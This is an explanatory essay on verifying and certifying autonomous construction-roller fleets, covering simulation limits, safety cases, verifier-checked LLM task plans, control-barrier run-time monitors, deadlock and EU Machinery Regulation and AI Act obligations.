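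*Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports a field trial of this kind, in which the robots checked for coming collisions as they moved, without a central computer. They detected all 140 deliberate attempts to force a collision, on average 3.2 seconds in advance. The paper calls this a sound method for assured swarm safety, but at 95% confidence, 140 successes in a row rule out only a miss rate above about 2.1%, or one in 47. One of the invented rollers needs 2.8 seconds to stop on loose fill, so a warning half a second shorter than average would come too late for it.

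### What simulation adds and where it misleads

A simulator running 100 times faster than real time on each of 100 computers could simulate 3 million group-hours in under two weeks. It can repeat one dangerous moment thousands of times with small changes, and it can include faults too dangerous to stage with people nearby, such as a brake failure. Firms that own no machines can also test this way. The Japanese open platform that Kasahara and colleagues used for their backhoe and crawler dump truck includes a simulator with virtual machines and a virtual test field.

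But those 3 million hours would put a limit only on the simulated fleet's failure rate. The cloakroom experiment gives a rare direct comparison between simulation and reality, because the more detailed of its two simulators ran the same code as the physical robots and modelled friction, collisions and sensor noise.

| Average time in a 200-second trial | Simulated robots | Physical robots |
|---|---|---|
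| A robot in the forbidden zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the buffer around it | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the buffer | 31 s | 80 s |

The simulator correctly predicted that the robots would break the requirement, but it underestimated the crowding in the buffer by a factor of four. Some of the difference may be chance, since the robots moved at random and the team ran only ten simulated and five physical trials. But the trials used five identical robots on a flat indoor floor, which is far easier to simulate than a construction site.

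Soil is probably the hardest part of a site to model. Suppose a simulator assumes the invented rollers slow down by 1 metre per second every second, but overnight rain halves that rate on part of the fill. A roller on the wet part then needs 4 metres to stop once its brakes act, instead of 2. If it is following a roller on dry ground and both brake at once, the gap between them shrinks by 2 metres, and they collide if the gap was smaller than that. A simulator that gives all six rollers the same grip will never produce this collision, however long it runs.

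As with radio outages, a simulator that treats the six scanners' failures as independent will almost never show all six failing together, but a real dust cloud can cover the whole fill and block them all at once. The simpler of the two cloakroom simulators assumed that robots detected objects perfectly. A simulator with that assumption can reveal a bad giving-way rule, but it can't show whether robots will fail to detect people.

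The manufacturer can reduce these errors by measuring braking, scanner range and radio gaps on site, then running the simulation with worse values than any it measured. A good way to test the simulator is to use it to predict the result of a physical trial before running the trial. If a fleet fails in simulation under generous assumptions, it almost certainly has a design fault. Passing is much weaker evidence that the design is sound, because the simulator may lack the condition that would make the fleet fail.

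### The AERoS process and its safety case

No single method is enough, so evidence from several has to be combined. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process for doing this for swarms, adapted from guidance on machine learning. It points out that existing robot standards, including ISO 10218, cover the safety of individual robots but not behaviour that emerges from the swarm as a whole.

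AERoS builds a safety case in six stages. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Each stage produces part of that argument in a diagram that links claims to evidence. The right-hand column of the table applies the stages to the invented site.

| Stage | What it adds to the safety case | Example for the six rollers |
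|---|---|---|
| Scope | Hazards, surroundings, sensors, communication and the intended group behaviour | Two waiting rollers can block the exit road |
| Safety requirements | Measurable limits for normal work, for faults and for the worst case | At least 4 metres of road stay clear, even if one roller breaks down |
| Data | What the tests have to cover and how to measure the results | Wet and dry fill, slopes, lost radio links, one to six rollers |
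| Group behaviour | The rules for each robot and the reasons for choosing them | Which roller gives way, and where it waits |
| Verification | A log of proofs, simulations and tests for each requirement | A model check of the giving-way rule, and measured stopping distances |
| Deployment | Expected differences between tests and reality, and trials of the whole system | A trial on a closed fill with a working all-stop |

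The most useful feature for construction is that the requirements must still hold when parts of the swarm fail. In one of the cloakroom examples, hard collisions over a day must increase by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots have completely lost communication. Many test plans cover only groups without faults, although a large group will often include a faulty robot.

The cloakroom swarm's numerical limits do not transfer to a construction site. They allow no hard collisions in a day of faultless operation and one in a day with faults. One collision might be tolerable for robots that weigh less than 3 kilograms, but not for 12-tonne rollers. Another requirement keeps the share of robots standing still outside the delivery area below 10%. In a group of six rollers, a single protective stop longer than ten seconds would breach that limit. The requirements also assume a dry, smooth floor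 with steps no higher than half a centimetre, which no fill can provide.

Abeywickrama and colleagues had one safety engineer review the requirements and checked nearly all of them in simulation. They acknowledge that they have not worked through the whole process on an example. The later cloakroom trials used requirements drawn from AERoS, and the robots broke one of them, which suggests that the process can expose an unsafe design. The process is weakest at the start, when the hazards are listed. If nobody thinks of the blocked road, the safety case will contain no claim about it, and the diagram will still look complete. A contractor should ask someone outside the design team to look for missing hazards on the actual site.

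### Fleets planned by language models

Some researchers now use language models to turn written instructions into plans for several robots. These plans are harder to check in advance because the model can produce a different one each time. The manufacturer cannot verify every plan before work starts, but it can verify a separate checker that every plan must pass.

*Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) tested software that translates written safety rules into temporal logic, checks a language model's plans against them and has faulty plans repaired. In the smallest scenario, two robots carried three parts to a shared assembly station under two rules, one setting the order of two actions and the other barring two things from happening at once. The language model alone satisfied the rules 50% of the time. Adding the software raised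 this to 92.5%, with an average of 1.8 repair attempts and a tenth of a second of checking.

A stronger language model would probably score higher without help, but a site manager still could not tell whether that day's plan was good. For the remaining 7.5%, where the system cannot repair the plan, it should reject it and leave the machines idle. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) takes this approach and treats the model's output only as a proposal. It lists ways a plausible plan can fail, such as exceeding a robot's remaining energy, putting tasks in the wrong order, giving two robots the same resource or crossing a safety boundary.

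*Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) splits the work further. A language model chooses a sequence of places for each robot to visit on a map of permitted moves, and conventional path-planning software works out the route between them. This would keep a model from sending the rollers on an unpermitted shortcut across an embankment, provided the map is up to date.

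A checker applies only the rules it contains. Suppose a supervisor types "finish the north side before the trucks arrive", and the model sends two rollers down the ramp together. The checker would reject this plan only if it had a rule allowing one roller on the ramp at a time. Even a correct plan can become dangerous after work begins if a roller brakes late or a truck arrives early. A run-time monitor therefore still has to check what each machine is about to do.

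## Safety limits enforced while the machines coordinate

The method of checking a language model's plans also works for single movements, whatever planner proposes them. A separate, simpler system called a run-time monitor checks each proposed movement and blocks or changes it if it would break a safety limit. The manufacturer can then focus its proofs and tests on the monitor, and doesn't have to repeat them whenever it updates the planner.

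Planners for construction machines need a separate safety check. *Decentralized and Asymmetric Multi-Agent Learning in Construction Sites* (2024) describes software that learned to coordinate a bulldozer and a dump truck and was tested in a laboratory with two mobile robots. Training the two together cut the collision rate from 49% to 21%, but a planner that still collides in about one run out of five cannot be the only safeguard on a 12-tonne machine.

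Fighter aircraft already carry a system of this kind. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground and did not have to determine why the pilot wasn't responding.

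### From proposal to fallback

Suppose a scheduler commands one of the six example rollers to continue at 2 metres per second. Several times a second, the monitor takes the positions and speeds of nearby machines, calculates where the roller would be a moment later if it followed the command, and checks whether it could still stop safely from there. If it could, the monitor lets the command through unchanged; otherwise, it overrides the command. Its last resort is a fallback action, which for a roller usually means braking to a standstill and staying there. Each machine has to perform its own safety functions, so the monitor belongs on the roller, not on the scheduler's server.

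The monitor has to look ahead because a collision can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. Similarly, two rollers closing at 4 metres per second on loose fill need 4 metres between them to stop, so at 3 metres apart they can no longer stop in time.

The monitor commonly overrides a command either by switching to a trusted backup controller or by making the smallest change that keeps the machine safe. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out a drawback of each. Switching confines the machine to conditions from which engineers know the backup works. Small corrections can cause chattering, in which the command jumps rapidly between values, and on a roller this could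 wear the brakes.

### A control barrier function for two rollers

A control barrier function is a common way to calculate the smallest change. The function h(x) turns the positions and speeds of the machines, written x, into a single number. The safe set contains every situation in which h(x) ≥ 0. For two rollers driving straight towards each other with a gap d between them, and a minimum permitted gap D, a simple choice is

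h = d − D

The monitor then limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. While the rollers are far apart, h is large and the gap may shrink quickly. The permitted rate approaches zero as h does, which keeps h from becoming negative. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) instead uses the squared distance minus D² for h, which is more convenient when robots move in two dimensions.

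The gap shrinks at the sum of the two speeds, so the condition becomes v₁ + v₂ ≤ α(d − D). If the planner proposes speeds p₁ and p₂, the monitor sets the speeds to the permitted pair that minimises (v₁ − p₁)² + (v₂ − p₂)². This is a quadratic programme, which a small computer can solve in a few milliseconds.

Suppose D is 2 metres and α is 0.5 per second. The table compares the resulting limit with the highest closing speed from which both rollers could still stop 2 metres apart, if each can slow down by 1 metre per second every second.

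| Gap | h | Permitted closing speed | Highest speed that full braking can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8 m | 4.0 m/s | 5.7 m/s |
| 6 m | 4 m | 2.0 m/s | 4.0 m/s |
| 4 m | 2 m | 1.0 m/s | 2.8 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

Two rollers approaching each other at a combined 4 metres per second start to slow down when they are 10 metres apart. At 6 metres, their combined speed may be at most 2 metres per second, or 1 each if they share it equally. If the planner proposes 2 metres per second for one roller and 1 for the other at that gap, the total is 1 metre per second too high. The smallest change takes half of the excess from each, leaving 1.5 and 0.5.

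The loose fill limits the engineer's choice of α. With α = 0.5, each roller must at first decelerate at 1 m/s², the most the fill allows. With α = 1, the rollers could keep their full speed until the gap was 6 metres, but would then have to brake twice as hard.

The last column uses a formula from *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016), which bases the limit directly on braking: closing speed ≤ √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)), where a₁ and a₂ are the two machines' decelerations. This limit saves time but leaves no spare braking capacity. Neither limit allows for the delay before the brakes act. With the 0.8-second delay assumed earlier, the gap would shrink by another 3.2 metres, so the first rule would have to start slowing the rollers at 13.2 metres instead of 10.

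### Sharing the avoidance among six rollers

Six rollers form 15 pairs, and each pair has its own limit. A central computer can solve for all six speeds at once, or each roller can solve a smaller problem with five limits, one for each other roller. Most of these limits have no effect at any given moment. Under the simple rule, a roller can ignore any roller more than 10 metres away, or 13.2 metres when the brake delay is included.

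When each roller does its own calculation, the two have to share responsibility for avoiding a collision. Grover and colleagues split it equally, so at a gap of 6 metres each roller may contribute at most 1 metre per second to the closing speed. In the example with proposals of 2 and 1 metres per second, the faster roller has to make the whole reduction, from 2 to 1, but neither needs data on the other's planned movements.

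Splitting the duty to avoid collisions equally works badly if one machine has much weaker brakes. Wang and colleagues divide the duty in proportion to braking ability. They tested this with three small robots that could change speed by 2 metres per second every second and one large robot that managed only 0.5. When a small robot met the large one, it took on four-fifths of the avoidance. The small robots turned aside while the large one kept going. On a construction site, an empty dump truck could likewise give way more than a full one. A truck with a human driver doesn't run this software, so a roller that meets one has to take on the whole duty, as it does when it meets a surveyor.

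Much of this research treats robots as discs, which doesn't suit rollers in neighbouring lanes. For example, a roller 5 metres long needs a disc at least 5 metres across, so if two of these rollers passed each other in lanes 3 metres apart, their discs would overlap and the monitor would stop them unnecessarily. To avoid this, the monitor must use each machine's real outline and heading, which takes more calculation.

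### Slots, geofences and speed limits

A barrier function between two machines acts as a speed limit that drops as they approach each other. Engineers can also reserve a stretch of ground for one machine at a time or draw a geofence, a stored boundary that a machine may not cross. A run-time monitor can enforce all these limits.

| Method | What it prevents | What it depends on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
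| Reserved space-time slot | Two machines in one place at the same time | A shared plan, and machines that keep to it | Ground stands empty during unused slots |
| Geofence | Leaving the work area or nearing an edge | An up-to-date map and accurate positions | Rollers cannot compact the strip beside the boundary |
| Speed limit near others | Closing too fast to stop | Neighbours' current positions and real braking strength | Slow work wherever machines gather |
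| Run-time monitor | Proposed actions that break any of these limits | All of the above, and a safe fallback | Needless stops when limits are cautious or data are missing |

On the invented site, reserved time slots suit the ramp. If the ramp is 40 metres long, a roller needs 20 seconds to drive down it. A roller that starts five seconds late in a 20-second slot is still 10 metres from the bottom when the slot ends, so the monitor should let the next roller in only when the ramp is empty, even if its slot has already started.

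Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, present a method that uses no timetable. Only one robot at a time may occupy the zone where two corridors cross, and the size of the zone depends on the robots' stopping distances. The method uses preferences about which robot gives way, but no fixed order. In a simulation with two robots, the one with precedence broke down 10 metres before the crossing, and the other, which had been giving way, went first. Under a fixed order, the second robot would have kept waiting for the broken one.

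### Collisions and needless stops in experiments

The most demanding recent test is in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Up to 30 simulated robots with five different ways of steering crossed a square 11 metres wide. With an ordinary barrier filter, at least two robots came closer together than the required distance in 86% of the 30-robot trials. The team added a second check that allows an action only if the robots could still brake to a standstill afterwards without breaking the limit. With this check, there were no violations in 150 trials with 10, 20 or 30 robots.

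With 30 robots, the extra check lowered the share that reached their goals within 50 seconds from 90.2% under the ordinary filter to 85.6%. The team also drove five real robots through a shared central area at up to 0.3 metres per second. The robots collided when they used the ordinary filter but got through safely with the extra check. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how the check would perform on rollers that travel nearly seven times as fast.

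Two trials used small drones. In *MROPE* (2026), four of them followed a ground robot round an indoor arena without colliding, despite realistic message delays. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trained drones with a barrier filter and then flew them without one. Every drone reached its goal without contact in 17 of 18 flights with three or five drones. Removing the filter saves computing during the flight, but the manufacturer can then no longer check it separately from the rest of the system. That separate check is the reason for using a filter on rollers, so this method would not suit them.

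A monitor must also avoid false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that can trigger a protective stop on a robot arm. It raised no alarms in fault-free runs. With no stop in place, the arm left the safe set in 83 of 180 runs with faults. According to *RESCUE* (2026), an alarm is useful only if it comes while an effective response is still possible. If two rollers were closing at full speed, an alarm at a gap of 3 metres would be correct but too late to help.

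Kim and colleagues measured how long before a violation a warning can come. The median was 0.10 to 0.15 seconds when the check considered only the predicted distance between robots, and 0.85 seconds when it also considered their closing speed. That would barely cover the 0.8-second brake delay assumed for the rollers, so a manufacturer would need a larger margin for heavy machines.

### Deadlock

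In the example with two rollers, the gap shrinks ever more slowly. After about nine seconds, it is within 10 centimetres of the 2-metre limit and the rollers have almost stopped. They are safe but will never get past each other, which is called a deadlock. Grover and colleagues prove that two robots driving straight at each other, each with a goal beyond the other, always deadlock under their filter, however strongly each one is set to head for its goal. Three of their real robots also got stuck until a person intervened.

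A small random nudge often frees deadlocked robots, but they may get stuck again. Giving one robot precedence is more dependable. Rostomyan and colleagues prove that their crossing cannot deadlock if one robot has precedence over all the others and every robot's own controller keeps commanding it forward. The robot that gives way has a longer journey. The proof covers only corridors that cross at an angle. If two rollers meet on a single-lane ramp, one has to reverse, so the contractor needs a passing place.

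Machines can also detect and resolve a deadlock. In *FORMULA* (2026), four simulated robots stalled at a crossing until software detected the stall and shifted their targets. In *Dynamic collision avoidance for multiple robotic manipulators* (2021), each robot arm detects its own deadlock and reports it to a central coordinator. A coordinator can account for the whole group, but it needs a working connection and reintroduces the single point of failure that a swarm avoids.

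### Wrong positions and late messages

A barrier function depends on accurate measurements of the distance between machines. Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2019), in *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates*, account for errors in position and movement when setting the limit. If each roller's position may be wrong by half a metre, the simplest worst-case remedy is to increase the minimum gap by 1 metre. The method works only if the errors have a known maximum. If a satellite receiver's reported position suddenly jumped by 10 metres, the error would exceed any margin practical on a busy site.

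In *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed*, Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt (2019) repeatedly sent 22 small robots across a circle, so that all their paths met in the middle. With an ordinary barrier function, wheel slip and lost messages left the robots too close together for a total of 138 seconds. Adding a margin for these disturbances reduced the total to zero and increased the calculation time only from 4.0 to 4.5 milliseconds.

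Delayed messages give wrong positions, as delayed video does on the supervisor's screen. Each message should therefore include the time of measurement, and the monitor should calculate the distance as if the sender had been approaching at full speed since then. If no newer message arrives, the receiving roller slows down and eventually stops. On a poor radio link, this could waste a lot of working time.

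The monitor can also be too slow. *Layered Safety* (2026) describes tests in which people rolled balls at a walking robot. A filter that planned ahead chose good movements but ran too slowly to avoid fast balls. Combining it with a simpler, faster filter gave the highest success rate, but the manufacturer must then verify both.

### Weak brakes on wet ground

If overnight rain halves the rollers' braking, the monitor's limit is wrong because it is based on full braking. It lets the rollers keep their speed until they are 6 metres apart, but they now need 8 metres to stop, so they collide at a closing speed of 2 metres per second.

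The remedy is to assume weak brakes from the start. In their simulation, Rostomyan and colleagues sized the crossing zone as if the robots had only 30% of their real braking strength. The same assumption would make the invented rollers start slowing down at a gap of about 15 metres instead of 6, so six rollers on a small fill would spend much of the day slowing down for each other.

Wang and colleagues offer a less demanding method. They prove that their robots stay safe if each one underestimates how hard its neighbours can brake, so a robot can begin with a low estimate and raise it after seeing a neighbour brake or accelerate harder. On a construction site, however, an estimate learned on dry ground may be too high after rain, so the rollers would have to return to the low estimate or make a test stop on the wet ground before starting work.

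### A roller that sends false data

A faulty roller may report that it is 5 metres further away than it is. If the true gap is 5 metres, the neighbouring machine calculates 10 metres and continues at full speed. An authentication code doesn't prevent this, because it verifies only who sent the message. An attacker who controls the roller can also use its secret key to authenticate false messages.

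As a safeguard, the neighbour can compare the reported gap with its own scanner's measurement and use the shorter one. This causes more needless braking, since the scanner may register a dust cloud as a machine. The rollers could also compare reports with each other. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in 1982 that a group exchanging unsigned messages can reach agreement despite one member sending false messages only if the group has at least four members, and despite two only if it has at least seven. Six rollers could therefore tolerate one that sends false reports, but they would need extra messages and take longer to decide. Even then, the position they agreed on could be wrong.

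*Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (Schildbach, 2025) describes a method that uses no messages between robots, partly because attackers can jam or forge them. Each robot keeps an emergency path in reserve and stays on its own side of a line halfway between itself and each neighbour. This removes the risk of false messages but still relies on every robot following the rules. If a roller fails to follow them and drives on, its neighbour can stop and still be hit at 2 metres per second. Preventing that collision requires something that stops the roller itself, such as an independent emergency stop or an earth bank.

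When a machine breaks down without endangering anyone, the rest of the fleet may be able to keep working. In *No Need to Stop the Fleet*, Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen (2026) simulated warehouse vehicles on a 50-by-50 grid and closed off a small "dead zone" around a fault. With 15 vehicles and a one-cell zone, the fleet finished about 210 jobs when vehicles heading for the zone drove in and stopped there, compared with 50 when the whole fleet stopped. The comparison overstates the dead zone's advantage because the stopped fleet never restarted. Letting vehicles drive into the zone would also be unacceptable if an injured surveyor were inside it.

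Vehicles could go round the zone instead. To prove that they would not collide, the team had to keep them at least 17 cells apart at all times. That left room for only five or six active vehicles, and the 15-vehicle fleet finished about 74 jobs. Cutting the spacing to four cells raised this to about 160, but with 25 vehicles, some collided in 3% of runs. With the proven spacing, a contractor would get less work done every day in return for a benefit on the rare days when something breaks.

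### When two limits conflict

Suppose three autonomous rollers are driving in a line and the first one stops. One safety limit requires the middle roller to brake so that it doesn't hit the first, but another requires it to keep moving because the last roller is following too closely to stop in time. No command satisfies both limits. *Asymmetric Design of Control Barrier Function for Multiagent Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) traces some of these conflicts to how robots divide responsibility for avoiding collisions, and shows that an uneven division can prevent them. An uneven division requires agreement in advance on which robots do more.

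Some controllers allow a robot to break a limit slightly when it has no other choice. Rostomyan and colleagues calculate the largest possible breach and enlarge the safety margin to absorb it. Even heavy penalties can't eliminate the breach entirely, because brakes have a maximum strength. On a site with people, the limits also need an order of priority. The monitor may relax the gap between two rollers to avoid hitting a surveyor, but it may never risk hitting a surveyor to preserve that gap.

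Kim and colleagues prevent the conflict earlier. Their software checks whether a proposed action would leave the robots able to stop safely. If it wouldn't, the software mixes the action with increasing amounts of braking until it passes. All the robots close enough to affect each other use the same mixture. When each robot chose its own, combinations that had passed the individual robots' checks failed the overall check in 26 of 50 trials with 30 robots. Sharing a mixture eliminated these failures, but increased full braking by robots near others from 0.7% to 8.6% of control steps.

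### The site model and the fallback

Much of what a monitor's software does can be proved mathematically. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) takes an unusually thorough approach, presenting a monitor for people and robots working together whose running program and computer-checked proofs share the same definitions. The monitor has not yet been used on physical robots. Such proofs cover what the monitor does with its inputs, but not whether those inputs describe the site correctly. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) finds that a barrier filter works with any planner, provided that the filter has complete information and a correct model of the machine. A construction site meets neither condition, because nobody can measure the grip under every metre of a fill, and the fill changes with each layer.

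The guarantee in Kim and colleagues' work also assumes that every pair of robots can still fall back on a safe stop when they come within range of each other. If two of the invented rollers come round opposite sides of a spoil heap and detect each other at a gap of 5 metres, they will collide even if the monitor works perfectly, because with the 0.8-second delay they together need 7.2 metres to stop. To stop 2 metres apart, they would have to approach the heap at no more than about 1.1 metres per second, or receive each other's positions by radio before they come into view.

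A successful stop may also leave a roller in an unsafe place, such as a soft embankment edge or the path of a truck whose driver has not seen it. The monitor has no safe action left there, so the contractor has to identify these places before work starts and lay out the lanes to avoid them.

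## Who assesses the fleet and its AI safety functions

In the EU, the manufacturer must declare that the six hypothetical rollers are safe before they start work. To do this, it assesses the risks, compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. The manufacturer of a single roller is easy to identify, but if a contractor combines rollers from several makers, the contractor may be the manufacturer of the fleet.

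### When a contractor becomes a manufacturer

Suppose the six hypothetical rollers come from three makers, two from each, and the contractor connects them to a coordinating program bought from a software company. Each maker has declared its own rollers safe as individual machines, but none has assessed how they behave around the other makers' rollers.

The contractor's position depends on whether the rollers form "an integral whole", which the European Union's Machinery Regulation treats as one machine. A program that assigns their lanes and decides which roller waits at the ramp would very probably make them a whole, but one that only displays their positions on a map would not.

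Under the Regulation, a manufacturer can be someone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use. A contractor that connects the rollers for its own site therefore becomes the manufacturer of the fleet. If an integrator (a firm that combines machines into a working system) delivers the fleet under its own name, the integrator is the manufacturer. When several firms do part of the work, the contract should name the one responsible for the whole.

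That firm's risk assessment must cover "risks resulting from interactions between machinery", such as two rollers blocking the exit road or colliding on the ramp. The firm must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years. Authorities can also request the source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. A contractor who bought the coordinating program may not have its source code, so the purchase contract should guarantee access to it.

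A roller maker cannot avoid its duties by delivering the roller without software, because the Regulation treats a machine as complete if it lacks only the software its manufacturer intended for it. A conversion kit that cannot do a job by itself may instead be partly completed machinery. Such machinery comes with assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation, and the firm that fits it has to assess the finished machine.

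If the fleet is first used in March 2027, the Regulation seems to apply to it as a whole, even if the makers sold the individual rollers under the older Machinery Directive in 2026.

### When a software update is a substantial modification

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine in the course of business takes on a manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. An unforeseen change that adds risk is substantial only if it also requires new protective devices tied into the safety controls, or extra stability or strength.

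An update that only changes the order in which the rollers compact their lanes is unlikely to be a substantial modification. But on loose fill, raising their speed from 2 to 3 metres per second would increase the distance needed between a roller and a person walking towards it from 8.1 to 13 metres. If the scanners reach only 10 metres, the rollers would need additional long-range scanners connected to the safety controls, so this update would very likely be a substantial modification.

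Some dangerous updates may fall outside the definition because correcting them requires no new protective device. Suppose an update cuts the minimum gap between rollers on the ramp from 6 metres to 3. If the upper roller then receives a stop command half a second late, it hits the lower one. Restoring the old setting would remove this danger. But section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires control systems to prevent changes to settings that could lead to hazardous situations, so the program should have blocked the shorter gap.

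A manufacturer can plan for updates by assessing a range of settings in advance. For the invented fleet, the range might cover up to six rollers, speeds up to 2 metres per second and ramp gaps of at least 6 metres. Updates within those limits would be foreseen. A general statement that the software "may be updated" would probably not be enough, because nobody can assess the risks of an unspecified change.

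Updates from the roller makers are harder to handle. One maker may plan to update its own two rollers without telling the contractor, who is the manufacturer of the fleet. If those rollers then brake later than before, the update could be a substantial modification of the fleet but not of the individual rollers. Whoever "carries out" the modification is responsible for it, and that could be the maker who sends the update or the contractor who installs it. The contractor should therefore block automatic updates to safety software and agree a notice period with each maker.

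The new duties cover only the affected machines if the risk assessment shows that the modification does not affect the others. In this example it probably would affect them, because the safe gap between two rollers depends on the brakes of both. The control system must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, which would help an investigator find out which version was running at the time of an accident.

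*Transformation of machinery* (2024), a guide from the Dutch technology industry association FME, says that thorough documentation matters in deciding whether a change is substantial. Official guidance on this is still missing. The Machinery Experts Group's *Machinery Regulation Editorial Group* (2025) lists substantial modification among the topics of a 70-member subgroup, but none of the four chapters that IBF Solutions listed as published in November 2026 covers it.

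### Which safety functions need an outside assessor

Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. For anything in Part A, the manufacturer must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. For anything in Part B, the manufacturer may do the assessment alone only if it fully applies harmonised standards that are specific to the product category and cover all the relevant requirements.

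| Item on the invented site | Likely place in Annex I | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Person detector that keeps learning on site | Part A | Notified body |
| Person detector with a fixed neural network | Disputed | Notified body, if it counts as self-evolving |
| Conventional laser scanner or safety controller, sold separately | Part B | Its maker, if suitable standards cover everything; otherwise a notified body |
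| Simple emergency stop button, sold separately | Neither | Its maker |
| Six rollers working as one fleet | Neither | The contractor or integrator |

The last row is the most surprising because the contractor may assess the rollers' behaviour as a group without any outside check, even though group behaviour is especially hard to verify. A contractor with no experience of such work could still hire an independent assessor, and a client could require this in the contract.

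Part A covers AI that ensures safety functions through "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A person detector that keeps adjusting itself to images from the fill clearly fits this description. But a maker can train a neural network in advance and freeze it before the roller starts work. On a plain reading, such a detector does not evolve, so Part A does not apply.

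The Commission's policy officer for machinery took a broader view at a webinar in February 2024. In the answers, published by CEN, a European standards organisation, as *Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new Machinery Regulation* (2024), a system counts as self-evolving if nobody can predict how it will react, and any degree of such behaviour is enough. A fixed neural network could therefore need assessment by a notified body, since its maker cannot foresee its response to every image.

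One participant replied that the law should have referred to predictability if it meant that. The answer was that national market surveillance authorities would decide, and the EU Court of Justice would if they disagreed. Applying the law to fixed networks as well as learning ones makes sense for safety, because either can miss a kneeling surveyor, but it stretches the word "evolving". Until there is a ruling, it is safer for the maker to use a notified body.

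The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confines a notified body's assessment to the embedded AI system, so the body would examine the roller's person detector but not its brakes or the other five rollers. The type-examination certificate lasts at most five years from its date of issue. A maker who obtained one in January 2026 would lose about a year of that, because certificates under the Regulation cannot be used before 20 January 2027.

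Certificates issued under the old Directive remain valid until they expire, but the European Commission explained in April that products may need a supplementary certificate for new requirements on AI or cybersecurity.

### Coordination software without a safety label

A coordinating program sold as a productivity tool may not qualify as a safety component. The Regulation's definition requires, among other things, that the machine can work without the component or with an ordinary one in its place, and a fleet cannot work as a fleet without its coordinating program.

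The program is still part of the fleet, and the fleet's manufacturer must ensure that neither a fault nor an error in its logic leads to a hazardous situation. If the program alone keeps two rollers from using the ramp at once, it performs a safety function, whatever it is called. If it also keeps learning as it works, the fleet contains a self-evolving system that ensures a safety function, and Part A applies to that system.

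An independent monitor on each roller would change this. If the monitors reliably enforce the ramp rule, a bad command from the program endangers no one, and there is a good argument that the program is ordinary control software. The monitor then needs the careful assessment. Annex II lists software that ensures safety functions as a safety component, but Annex I has no separate entry for it. A maker that sells a monitor with fixed rules purely as software could therefore probably assess it alone. The same monitor sold as a control box may count as a logic unit, which is in Part B.

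### The 2026 change to the AI Act

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain regulations and requires third-party assessment. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply directly to machinery, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

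It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the high-risk requirements no longer apply to machinery directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law it adopts under powers granted by the Parliament and the Council. The act must apply by 2 August 2028.

The amending law also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which will help decide what the delegated act covers. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A coordinating program whose failure could send two rollers into each other might therefore qualify, even if its purpose is only to optimise performance. A software supplier might cite the recitals, which state that AI intended solely for automation or performance optimisation has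 no safety function, to argue that the program is exempt. However, the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the exemption for performance software as limited to cases where failure poses no health or safety risk.

### What human oversight would have meant

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and override it. The overseer must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

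The supervisor of the invented rollers would need to know, for example, that the person detector often misses kneeling people in dust, and that someone may be on the fill even when the screen shows no one. The Machinery Regulation's supervisory function provides a view and alerts and lets the supervisor give a few orders, but its wording does not cover automation bias or the detector's limits.

Article 14 has no exception for driving, unlike the Machinery Regulation's rules on emergency stops. But its stop applies to the AI system, and switching off a person detector while the roller keeps moving would increase the danger. The Commission could use the delegated act to require that interrupting a safety-related AI system also stops the machine.

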